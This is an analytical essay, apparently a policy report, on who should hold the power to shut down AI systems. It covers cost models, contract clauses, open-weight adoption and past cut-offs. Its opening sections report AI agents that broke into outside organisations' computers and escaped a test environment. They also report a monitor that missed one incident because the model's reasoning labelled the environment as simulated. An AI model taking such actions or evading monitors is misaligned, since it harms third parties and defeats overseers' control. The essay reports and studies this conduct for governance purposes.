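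Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review turned up the first suspicious records. By then the earliest of the four incidents was six months old. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the incidents it disclosed in July, and neither had noticed anything. In a separate case that it disclosed on 20 July, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

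This account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The terms of the outside investigation excluded the company's handling of the incident and allowed the company to redact non-public information. Still, a company has little reason to claim falsely that its staff saw an alarm and let the test continue.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and the company eventually wants to automate shutdown in such cases. That makes sense for research, where a needless pause delays the developer's work a little. If a developer applied the same rule to its customers, it would sometimes cut off a hospital over an unconfirmed suspicion.

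None of these incidents happened in a customer's deployment. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it disclosed in July. A bank therefore can't use these incidents to estimate how often its own agent would break into somebody else's computers. But they make the possibility hard to dismiss, especially for a downloaded model whose user has removed the safeguards.

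### Buyers want a stop too

Some customers already ask for the power to shut down the AI they buy. Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, explains their reasoning in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Companies know they do not control a vendor's system, and large ones do not always know when a vendor has switched on an AI feature, so if the system does something they don't want, they need to "be able to make it stop."

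Other law firms describe similar clauses. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation Part 2* (2025) reports that contracts are beginning to include "kill-switch" rights, which let the customer suspend an agent immediately. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a customer without an explicit right may be unable to suspend or override an agent in real time. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends settling who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority, require more human review or restore an earlier version.

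A customer might also want to stop using an AI system for reasons other than danger. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for US federal agencies, has proposed a clause that would let the government suspend use of an AI system that fails its "Unbiased AI Principles". Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) adds that the government could test for bias without disclosing its methods. A supplier might well think this gives the buyer leverage.

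Lawyers' advice shows what careful customers might ask for, but not how many signed contracts include it. Many organisations also seem poorly prepared to stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 specialists and found that 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*.

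A customer's shutdown is usually narrower than a developer's. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of disabling a support agent that issues refunds against company policy. Other customers' agents running on the same model would keep working. Buyers who want this power are not asking for the developer to have it too, just as an air force that wants to be able to ground its own jets is not asking for the manufacturer to be able to ground them.

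### Why should the developer hold it?

In every incident except the UK institute's test, the developer was running the agents itself. The incidents show that whoever runs an agent needs a way to stop it. A customer can agree with that and still want no one else to have power over its agents. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu citing such incidents as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Act. But giving developers the power to stop a customer's agents needs further justification, because the customer could have its own way to stop them.

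Developers can argue that all copies of a model share its faults and that they are best placed to find them. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the ones it had found, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. When it also tested several models in a recreation of one of the failures, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. A bank that sees only its own agents' records could not carry out that search, and might treat a failure as a one-off when hundreds of other customers were having the same problem.

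The developer's advantage is easy to exaggerate. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal that its models would behave this badly. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. And Hugging Face knew that agents were attacking it before OpenAI knew.

The customer knows more than the developer about what a shutdown would interrupt. Clifford Chance advises companies to map the processes in which an agent acts and work out the worst case for each. A developer that sees a hospital's requests may not know whether nurses can do the agent's work by hand, or whether enough of them are on duty. Verizon had this sort of knowledge when it delayed Samsung's update until after the holidays. Bhargava says that companies must decide when and how far to use a stop, so that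 it protects them without crippling the technology they have paid for. *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks*, from Today's General Counsel, advises companies to include kill-switch scenarios in their business continuity plans.

When the danger comes from the AI itself, warning customers about a fault and letting each decide when to stop may be too slow. That approach could be enough if customers only lacked information. Samsung's recall worked largely this way, since most owners returned their phones before the final update. But OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A company that received a warning on Friday evening might not read it until the damage was done.

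A customer might also read the warning and keep using the AI. Suppose a company's AI sales agent finds new clients partly by breaking into competitors' records. The competitors bear most of the harm, and the company would lose sales by turning the agent off, so better information will not necessarily persuade it to do so. Somebody else needs the power to stop the agent, or at least to make the company stop it.

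A cloud company or a regulator could hold the power to shut down an AI instead of the developer, which has reasons to hesitate because a shutdown costs it revenue and draws attention to a fault in its product. Mayer Brown suggests that in contracts with firms that install AI agents, whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. By that standard, a developer that can shut down an AI should be liable both for using that power wrongly and for failing to use it. Anthropic's terms, however, disclaim liability for suspensions.

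### When the harm falls on outsiders

A simple model shows how a sensible buyer could refuse a stop that would benefit society. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not estimate any real risk. The buyer chooses between a system that the developer can stop and a rival that the developer cannot stop. It accepts the stoppable system if

v + s(h − k) > eL

where:

- v is the stoppable system's yearly advantage over the rival, in quality or price ($0.2 million);
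- s is the yearly chance of a justified shutdown (5 per cent);
- h is the harm to the buyer that such a shutdown averts ($10 million);
- k is what the outage costs the buyer ($4 million);
- e is the yearly chance of an abusive or mistaken shutdown;
- L is the cost of that shutdown ($50 million).

The left side is the buyer's expected yearly benefit, 0.2 + 0.05 × (10 − 4), or $0.5 million. The right side is its expected yearly loss from shutdowns that should not happen. The two sides are equal when e is 1 per cent, and the buyer refuses if e is higher.

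Society also benefits when a justified shutdown averts harm to third parties. If this harm, x, is $40 million, the benefit becomes 0.2 + 0.05 × (10 + 40 − 4), or $2.5 million, and society should accept the stoppable system until e reaches 5 per cent. This limit is higher than the buyer's by sx/L, or four percentage points, only because the buyer does not pay for the harm to third parties.

Suppose e is 3 per cent. The buyer expects to lose $1.5 million a year to unjustified shutdowns and gain $0.5 million in benefits, so choosing the rival saves it $1 million. That choice adds $2 million a year in expected harm to outsiders. The model already counts the stop's safety benefit, so the buyer may fully believe that the developer built the stop for safety and still refuse it. Buyers' rejection of stoppable AI therefore wouldn't prove that they ignored its purpose, as premise 3 of the argument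 from analogy claims.

The limits move a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the model | Buyer refuses above | Society refuses above |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 5% |
| The buyer's own stop handles four-fifths of justified cases (s = 1%) | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| The rival is better value by $0.3 million a year (v = −0.3) | 0% | 4% |
| A good backup cuts the cost of an unjustified shutdown (L = 10) | 5% | 25% |
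| The buyer pays for half the harm to third parties | 3% | 5% |

If a buyer can stop its own agents, both the buyer and society have less need for the developer to be able to stop them. The value of s should therefore include only shutdowns that the buyer would not have carried out itself. These cases may be worse than average for outsiders, however, because a buyer has the least reason to act when someone else bears the harm. If the rival is cheap enough, the buyer will refuse a developer's stop even when it is certain that nobody will ever misuse it.

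In the model, an unjustified shutdown costs more than twelve times as much as a justified one. That could be reasonable for coercion, because the developer or its government could choose the worst moment and prolong the outage until the buyer gave in. L would then include the cost of the concession. A brief mistake might cost no more than a justified outage. If every unjustified shutdown cost only $4 million, the buyer would tolerate a 12.5 per cent chance of one each year. The result therefore depends heavily on the buyer's fear of a long or hostile cut-off, and much less on occasional errors.

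The model leaves out some things, which may make the stop look better than it is. It assumes that a justified shutdown comes in time to prevent the harm, but OpenAI stopped its test six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. It also ignores the harm a shutdown does to outsiders, such as a hospital's patients. If each unjustified shutdown cost them another $50 million, society's limit would fall from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. And it treats the buyer as indifferent to risk, though a small company that a $50 million loss would bankrupt might well refuse even if the chance of that loss were far below 1 per cent. The developer's caution affects both sides of the inequality, because acting on weaker evidence will catch more real dangers and cause more false alarms.

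Making the customer pay for harm to outsiders would bring its limit closer to society's. The law may already do this to some extent. Clifford Chance says that standard contracts generally give the customer no clear way to recover the cost of third-party claims over an agent's actions, and that suppliers typically cap their liability at the fees the customer pays. A customer that expects such claims has a selfish reason to want dangerous agents stopped. But victims can only claim for harm they know about. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July learned from Anthropic that Claude had been inside their systems. If a customer's agent had done the same and nobody had checked its records, they would not have known to sue.

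## Does it matter that AI is a continuing service?

A farmer who buys a tractor takes the whole machine home, but a bank that buys access to a hosted model receives only answers to its requests and can use the model only as long as the supplier keeps running it. This difference affects how easily the supplier can stop the product, what it can change after the sale, how many customers a stop affects at once, and how hard it is for a buyer to leave. Some of these effects give buyers more reason to resist a developer's shutdown power, and others give them less.

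### Nothing has to be hidden

A hosted model needs no concealed switch, because its developer can stop answering requests. The developer therefore cannot plausibly deny that it could stop serving a customer, whereas officials could deny that the F-35 had a switch.

A government can also cut off a service more completely than it can disable a jet. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that American export controls developed around separate transfers of identifiable items and fit awkwardly with a model that anyone can call at any time. Once a government has allowed a jet to be exported, it can block only later deliveries, such as parts. But if each answer from a hosted model counts as a delivery, the government can stop the whole service with one order.

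Suspending a model also takes effect immediately. An air force without American parts could keep some jets flying for a while, but a bank's next request to a suspended model would fail. IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 senior executives in which 81 per cent said a seven-day outage at an AI vendor would cause severe or critical disruption. IBM sells cloud and AI services, so it benefits when companies worry about depending on its rivals. But the executives had some experience to draw on, since they reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the previous two years.

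On the other hand, the bank never owned the model, so it has weaker grounds to complain about not fully controlling it than the farmers, who had bought their machines. The bank also pays for the model as it uses it. Turkey had already paid for jets it never received, but a developer that cuts off a customer starts losing that customer's payments the same day. That discourages a developer from cutting customers off casually. It does much less to discourage a government from ordering a cut-off, because the developer bears the loss.

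A hosted model is easy to stop, which strengthens resistance among buyers who fear a government or cannot stop work for a day. Buyers who mainly dislike locks on their own property have less to object to with a hosted model than with a tractor.

### Updates can change the product quietly

A developer can replace a hosted model with a new version overnight, or change its instructions and safety filters, and the customer's software will keep working. The executives in IBM's survey reported unexpected changes, including price increases, usage restrictions, model retirements and worsening performance, none of which requires cutting customers off.

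The customer can hardly check what has changed. Suppose a bank uses a model to sort complaints, and the model gets a proportion p₁ of them right before an update and p₂ after it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5 per cent level of statistical significance, the bank has to check roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions from before the update and as many from after it. If accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent, n is about 140, which a few clerks could manage in a day or two. If it falls only to 93 per cent, n is about 2,200. A narrow change would be harder still to find. The model might become less helpful only on complaints about one company, and a random sample might contain none of those. Even a bank that proved its model had got worse would not know whether the developer had been saving money, fixing a safety problem or trying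 to harm it.

Customers may not know whose model they are using. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Outsiders can discover some things that a supplier has not announced, but customers cannot count on them to do so.

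A downloaded model is easier to check in one respect, because the bank can compute a digital fingerprint of the file and confirm each morning that nobody has altered it. The bank still cannot be sure what the model will do, since the original file may have contained faults that the bank's tests missed.

Secret changes give a supplier little leverage, because a buyer cannot give in to a demand it has not heard. To win a concession, the supplier would have to announce the threat, which would end the secrecy. Secret changes are better suited to sabotage or cutting costs. Updates can also spare customers a shutdown. Samsung limited the Note 7's charging before it disabled the phone, and a developer can similarly block one dangerous use of a model and leave the rest running. This means a buyer that trusts its supplier has less to fear from a safety measure. But a promise never to cut off access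 is not enough for a buyer that distrusts its supplier, because the supplier could still make the product worse.

### One fault in every copy

Manufactured goods vary from unit to unit, and Samsung received reports of overheating for only a tiny fraction of its Note 7 phones. But every copy of a given version of a model has the same parameters, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will usually work on the others. A developer that discovers such an input may have to stop the model for all its users, whether they are hospitals or hobbyists.

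Suppose a hospital uses version 5 of a hosted model to sort patients' messages by urgency, and a hobbyist uses it to write dialogue for a game. The developer learns that a certain phrase, hidden in an incoming message, makes any agent running version 5 send its user's files to a stranger. Criminals are already using the phrase, and a repair will take two days. Leaving version 5 running until then would cost hospitals $3 million and all other customers $9 million. Shutting it down would cost hospitals $6 million, because staff sorting messages by hand would miss some urgent ones, and would cost other customers $2 million. Switching everyone to the older version 4, which is slower and makes more mistakes, would cost customers $2.5 million in total.

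| Developer's response | Harm from the flaw | Harm from lost or worse service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep version 5 running | $12m | $0 | $12m |
| Stop it for everyone | $0 | $8m | $8m |
| Stop it for everyone except hospitals | $3m | $2m | $5m |
| Move everyone to version 4 | $0 | $2.5m | $2.5m |

Stopping version 5 for everyone is better than leaving it on, but it makes the hospitals $3 million worse off so that other customers can avoid a larger loss. Exempting the hospitals would cost less, if the developer could identify them. But many hospitals might reach the model through a software company's account, where the developer cannot tell them from the company's other clients. Criminals would also turn to whichever customers still had the flaw. If that pushed the harm to hospitals above $6 million, exempting them would be worse than stopping the model for everyone.

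Falling back to version 4 saves $5.5 million compared with a complete shutdown if version 4 does not have the same flaw. It might have the flaw, because developers often reuse data and training methods from one version to the next. If q is the probability that it does, the expected cost of falling back is 2.5 + 12q million dollars. Falling back is then cheaper than a complete shutdown if q is below about 46 per cent, and cheaper than exempting the hospitals if q is below about 21 per cent. The developer could reduce the uncertainty by testing the phrase on version 4 before moving anyone to it.

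An older version may also have other faults. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 behaved far worse than two newer models, so going back to it could have increased the danger. For a fallback to work, the developer also has to keep the old version ready to run, with enough computers to serve everyone, and the hospital has to test its software with that version before the emergency.

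A fallback from the same developer does not protect the hospital against leverage, because a supplier that wanted a concession would withhold version 4 as well. The hospital needs a second supplier or its own copy of a model, and it needs to know that the main system and the backup do not share a dependency. In IBM's survey, 91 per cent of executives said they did not fully understand their dependencies across AI vendors, models and infrastructure. A hospital in that position might discover during an outage that its backup product runs on the model that has just stopped.

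Shared faults should therefore shift the main objection from coercion to badly timed shutdowns. A supplier that can stop a model only for everyone cannot easily use a shutdown to pressure one buyer, but a hospital can lose its service over a danger that falls mostly on other people. Grounding a type of airliner also affects every airline that flies it, but those airlines do the same kind of work and face the same danger.

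### Leaving is easier, up to a point

Replacing an AI model can take much less time than replacing a fighter fleet. DoorDash, the American food delivery company, told two US House committees investigating Chinese AI models that it could replace these models almost immediately in most of its uses. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

That range may explain why 71 per cent of the executives in IBM's survey said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. Sending requests to a different model can be as simple as changing a setting, but a company may also have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests, retrain its staff and get a regulator's approval again. A company with several suppliers can't necessarily replace one with another. Most organisations in the survey said they used several vendors deliberately, but the leading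 reasons were that business units had chosen independently and that different countries required different vendors.

A buyer may also have to accept a weaker model. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between Chinese and American models roughly indicates how much capability a buyer gives up. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House committee on China, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee, warned against assuming a safe six-month lead in areas such as cybersecurity. It cited a model that the Chinese company Zhipu had released by September. According to an American developer, the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which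 Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By that comparison, Chinese models still trail American ones by a little less than six months.

Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the job. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business software company DevRev, told Gillin (*Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026) that open-weight models are almost as accurate as frontier ones on the company tasks DevRev tests. A retailer that uses AI to answer questions about refunds might lose nothing by switching, but a security firm looking for software flaws could lose a great deal if its opponents kept the stronger model.

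Being able to switch AI suppliers easily has opposite effects on buyers' resistance. A worried buyer can leave, which an air force with 35 jets on order can't do cheaply. But the buyer also has less to worry about, because a supplier has little leverage over a customer that could switch models within days. A sensible company might keep using the best hosted model and regularly test a replacement. We should therefore expect many buyers to arrange backups, and those with deeply embedded systems to be the most worried but the least likely to switch.

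### How far open-weight models spread in 2026

AI use is usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. By that measure, open-weight models spread very quickly in 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a service that gives customers access to models from dozens of laboratories. Gillin reports figures from a similar gateway run by the software company Vercel. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives percentages from Databricks, a data company that measures use by its business customers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) puts the number of organisations in the Databricks data at more than 10,000. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates use by businesses more broadly. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which sells hosted models.

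| Source | Earlier open-weight share of use | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% (December 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) |
| Vercel, from Gillin | 7% (December 2025) | 56% (August 2026) |
| Databricks, from Blake | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Menlo Ventures | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) |

Open models' share of spending is much smaller. Hosted models with private weights still receive nearly three-quarters of customer spending through OpenRouter, and Menlo puts open models at only 4 per cent of business spending. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Reflection, attributes about 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI through programming interfaces to three providers.

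Token counts probably exaggerate how much important work has moved. AI agents reread their instructions and earlier results at every step, so on OpenRouter an average request from an agent carried about 24 times as many tokens as one from a person. A company that gives its repetitive agent work to a cheap model will move many tokens but little important work. Spending tends to understate the shift, because open-weight models cost less per token and a company that downloads one may pay the developer nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid none of the Chinese developers whose models they used.

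Users of an open-weight model are not necessarily safe from a cut-off. Databricks' comparison of open-weight and proprietary models counts only models that Databricks itself hosts, so the customers in it may not have downloaded any model. A developer such as Zhipu could not stop these customers from using its model, but Databricks could. The customers could then look for another host. On OpenRouter, several companies often compete to serve the same model, and the number of companies running models for its users grew from 78 to 131 over the year.

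### Price or fear?

The House report attributes the adoption of Chinese open-weight models to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, based it partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who described the choice of Chinese models as one of the "bottom line resource decisions" that ignore security.

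These were American companies, however, with little reason to expect their own government to cut them off for being foreign. A European bank might worry more. Business Quarter's *Geopolitical risks reshape enterprise technology procurement* (2026) describes an August survey by the research firm Omdia of 450 technology professionals in Europe and North America. Fifty-four per cent were very or extremely concerned about losing access to existing technology, and 72 per cent were looking for ways to depend less on American suppliers. The survey covered technology in general and did not establish how many respondents had moved anything away from those suppliers. Keepit, which paid for the survey, sells backup services and could benefit from such fears.

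Some sellers expect buyers' fear of losing a hosted model to bring them customers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that after the June shutdown the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls". Advertising is evidence of what sellers think buyers worry about, but nobody appears to have counted the buyers who left a hosted model because of this fear.

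Asking what buyers would give up is a better way to separate the motives. A company that switched for price would return if the hosted model became cheaper. One that feared a cut-off would pay extra for independence, run the model on its own machines and move its most critical work first. In IBM's survey, 72 per cent of executives said they would accept a 20 per cent increase in vendor costs for more strategic flexibility. In Omdia's, only 26 per cent would accept less reliable service in return for more control over their data. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many buyers would pay something for independence and fewer would tolerate more outages for it.

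So far, buyers seem to have chosen open-weight models more to save money than to avoid being cut off. Open-weight models have gained most when use is measured in tokens, which gives heavy weight to cheap bulk work, while proprietary models have kept most of the spending. Customisation makes the two motives harder to separate, because a company that wants to adapt a model to its own data wants some of the same control as one that fears a cut-off. Still, a hosted developer that gave up its shutdown power would probably not win back most of the customers it has lost, because its models would be no cheaper or easier to customise.

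Open weights may also create a new dependence. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage. The House report says that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It adds that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That leverage would apply only to future versions. Some users face a more immediate threat from Washington, where the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure.

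### Nobody can recall the copies

Open weights have the same safety drawback whatever the buyer's motive for choosing them. If the hospital's version 5 had been an open-weight model, its developer could only have published a repair and left users to install it. The hospital might have done so that weekend, the hobbyist might never have heard of the repair, and a company with the model deep inside another product might have needed months.

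Some users would not know that the warning concerned them. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. When Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks, telephone companies could at least find the equipment on their towers. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models behind a product. This would help honest suppliers warn their customers, but it would not retrieve any copies.

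It would do even less about people who want the dangerous version. The House report estimates that somebody could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool running on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Hoefer says that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, and considers this the best argument for controlling it early, before anyone has proved that it is new.

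## Have AI developers cut off access only for safety?

Defenders of hosted AI value the developer's power to withdraw a dangerous version. Developers have used that power for safety, but also to keep their models from competitors, to exclude companies with Chinese owners and to stop customers from getting more use out of a subscription than its price allowed for.

### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, because such ratings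 can favour agreeable answers.

Complaints spread within days, including reports that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025). On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users had wanted the update gone, nobody lost access to ChatGPT, and OpenAI won no concession from anyone by withdrawing it. The remaining criticism was mostly about openness. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good engineering report on an outage (Willison, 2025).

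The rollback is nevertheless an easy case, because a working predecessor was ready and the faulty version had been out for only a few days, so hardly any business could have come to depend on it. OpenAI had also missed a chance to avoid the problem when it released the model because users in a small trial liked it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

Later safety shutdowns are weaker evidence of how developers treat customers. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own tests after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, and Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a government order.

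### Keeping Claude from competitors

In early June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude 3.x models to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool. News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In a response now available as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf complained that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice and said it had always been willing to pay.

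Anthropic first said it was reserving its limited computing capacity for lasting partnerships. Within days, its co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the main reason, the reported sale, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He still mentioned capacity as a second reason. But The American Bazaar noted that competing coding tools, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have had direct access to the newer Claude 4 models from launch, while Windsurf did not. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew, so Anthropic had cut it off over a possible change of owner.

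Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that host Claude and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. It stopped giving free users direct access to the Claude 3.x models, but they could still use those models in Windsurf by connecting their own Anthropic accounts, so Anthropic cannot have thought the models too dangerous for these users. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf had collapsed by then, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had agreed to buy it instead.

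Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude around the start of August. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes WIRED's report that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, which forbid using Claude to build a competing product. According to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025), OpenAI replied that it used its access for benchmarking and safety improvements, which it described as standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for those purposes, but it was unclear whether OpenAI's use would qualify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. If OpenAI's account was accurate, the cut-off risked hindering safety work. GPT-5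 still came out within days, so the cut-off did not noticeably hinder OpenAI's product.

Neither cut-off was strictly leverage, because Anthropic is not known to have demanded anything in return for restoring access. It did not want to supply a competitor, which is an ordinary commercial decision. But a customer whose product stops working is harmed as much as if it had been blackmailed, and it can't regain access by giving in. A promise never to use shutdowns to extract concessions would not have protected Windsurf.

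### Owners and armies

In September 2025 Anthropic barred from its services companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve, such as China. The bar took effect immediately and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), extended to the barred companies' operations abroad. Anthropic argued that the law in such countries could force these firms to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that they might use Claude to develop military tools.

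Anthropic also had a partly commercial concern. The Decoder reported that it worried such firms could speed up their own AI development through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Alibaba, which the rule could affect, makes the competing Qwen models. But Anthropic was also giving up business, and TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on its revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes a purely commercial motive less likely, though a company might accept such a loss to slow down a competitor.

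A rule based on ownership cuts off harmless customers as well as dangerous ones. Suppose a Chinese-owned shipping firm in Singapore used Claude only to translate invoices. It would lose access just as a weapons laboratory would, and could not regain it by changing its behaviour. Alibaba could use its own models instead. The shipping firm could also switch to Alibaba's models, and would probably conclude that American suppliers choose their customers by nationality.

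Later that month, Microsoft cut off some services to a customer because of how the customer was using them. On 6 August, the *Guardian* had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms prohibit that use. The company disabled some subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

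The customer was Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, which had reportedly turned to Microsoft because its own computers could not hold so many calls. By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft told the defence ministry of its decision late in the week before the announcement, according to *Guardian* reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials said the unit had expected the cut-off, had already backed up the data and had lost no operational capability (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). If they were right, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

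Microsoft was trying to prevent misuse, so this counts as a safety shutdown. But Smith's letter acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue. Some Israeli reporters thought a major American technology company had "openly imposed sanctions on Israel" for the first time. Berger supports companies acting as a check on surveillance, but warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cut-offs become common.

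### Ordinary customers

Ordinary customers can lose access too. In February 2026 Google suspended many users of Antigravity, its AI coding platform. They had used Gemini models at subsidised prices by connecting Antigravity to OpenClaw, an outside program for running AI agents, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*. Google gave no warning, and some users reported also losing linked services such as Gmail.

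Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind publicly justified the cutoff by blaming a "massive increase in malicious usage" that had made the service worse for others, Tech Digest reported. Much of the problem, though, seems to have been customers running more work through a cheap subscription than Google had planned for. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* noted developers' objection that the terms did not explicitly forbid such connections. Google did have other users to protect from a slow service, but it could have protected them by blocking the connection and leaving the accounts open.

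In April 2026 Anthropic cut off an entire company with more than 60 accounts. It cited a violation of its usage policy but did not say what the company had done, and the company could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the service, and Tom's Hardware reported that the only apparent explanation for the cutoff was a false positive, probably from an automated system. If so, this was the kind of mistaken shutdown that some buyers of earlier products had feared.

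The cases sort as follows:

| Cut-off or withdrawal | Who was affected | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Everyone using the update | Safety |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | One customer, for its expected owner | Commercial |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | One competitor, for its conduct | Commercial |
| Anthropic and Chinese-controlled firms, September 2025 | Many customers, by ownership | Mixed: national security and competition |
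| Microsoft and Unit 8200, September 2025 | One military unit, for its conduct | Mixed: preventing misuse, under public and staff pressure |
| Google and OpenClaw users, February 2026 | Many customers, for their conduct | Mixed: protecting the service and its pricing |
| Anthropic and the company with 60 accounts, April 2026 | One customer | Unclear, apparently a mistake |

These cases can't show what share of all cut-offs are commercial. Reporters take an interest when a well-known company loses access, but they are unlikely to hear from a fraudster whose account a developer has closed. Routine action against misuse may therefore be far more common than the table suggests. But the Windsurf case alone refutes the claim that developers cut off access only for safety.

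### What the contracts allow

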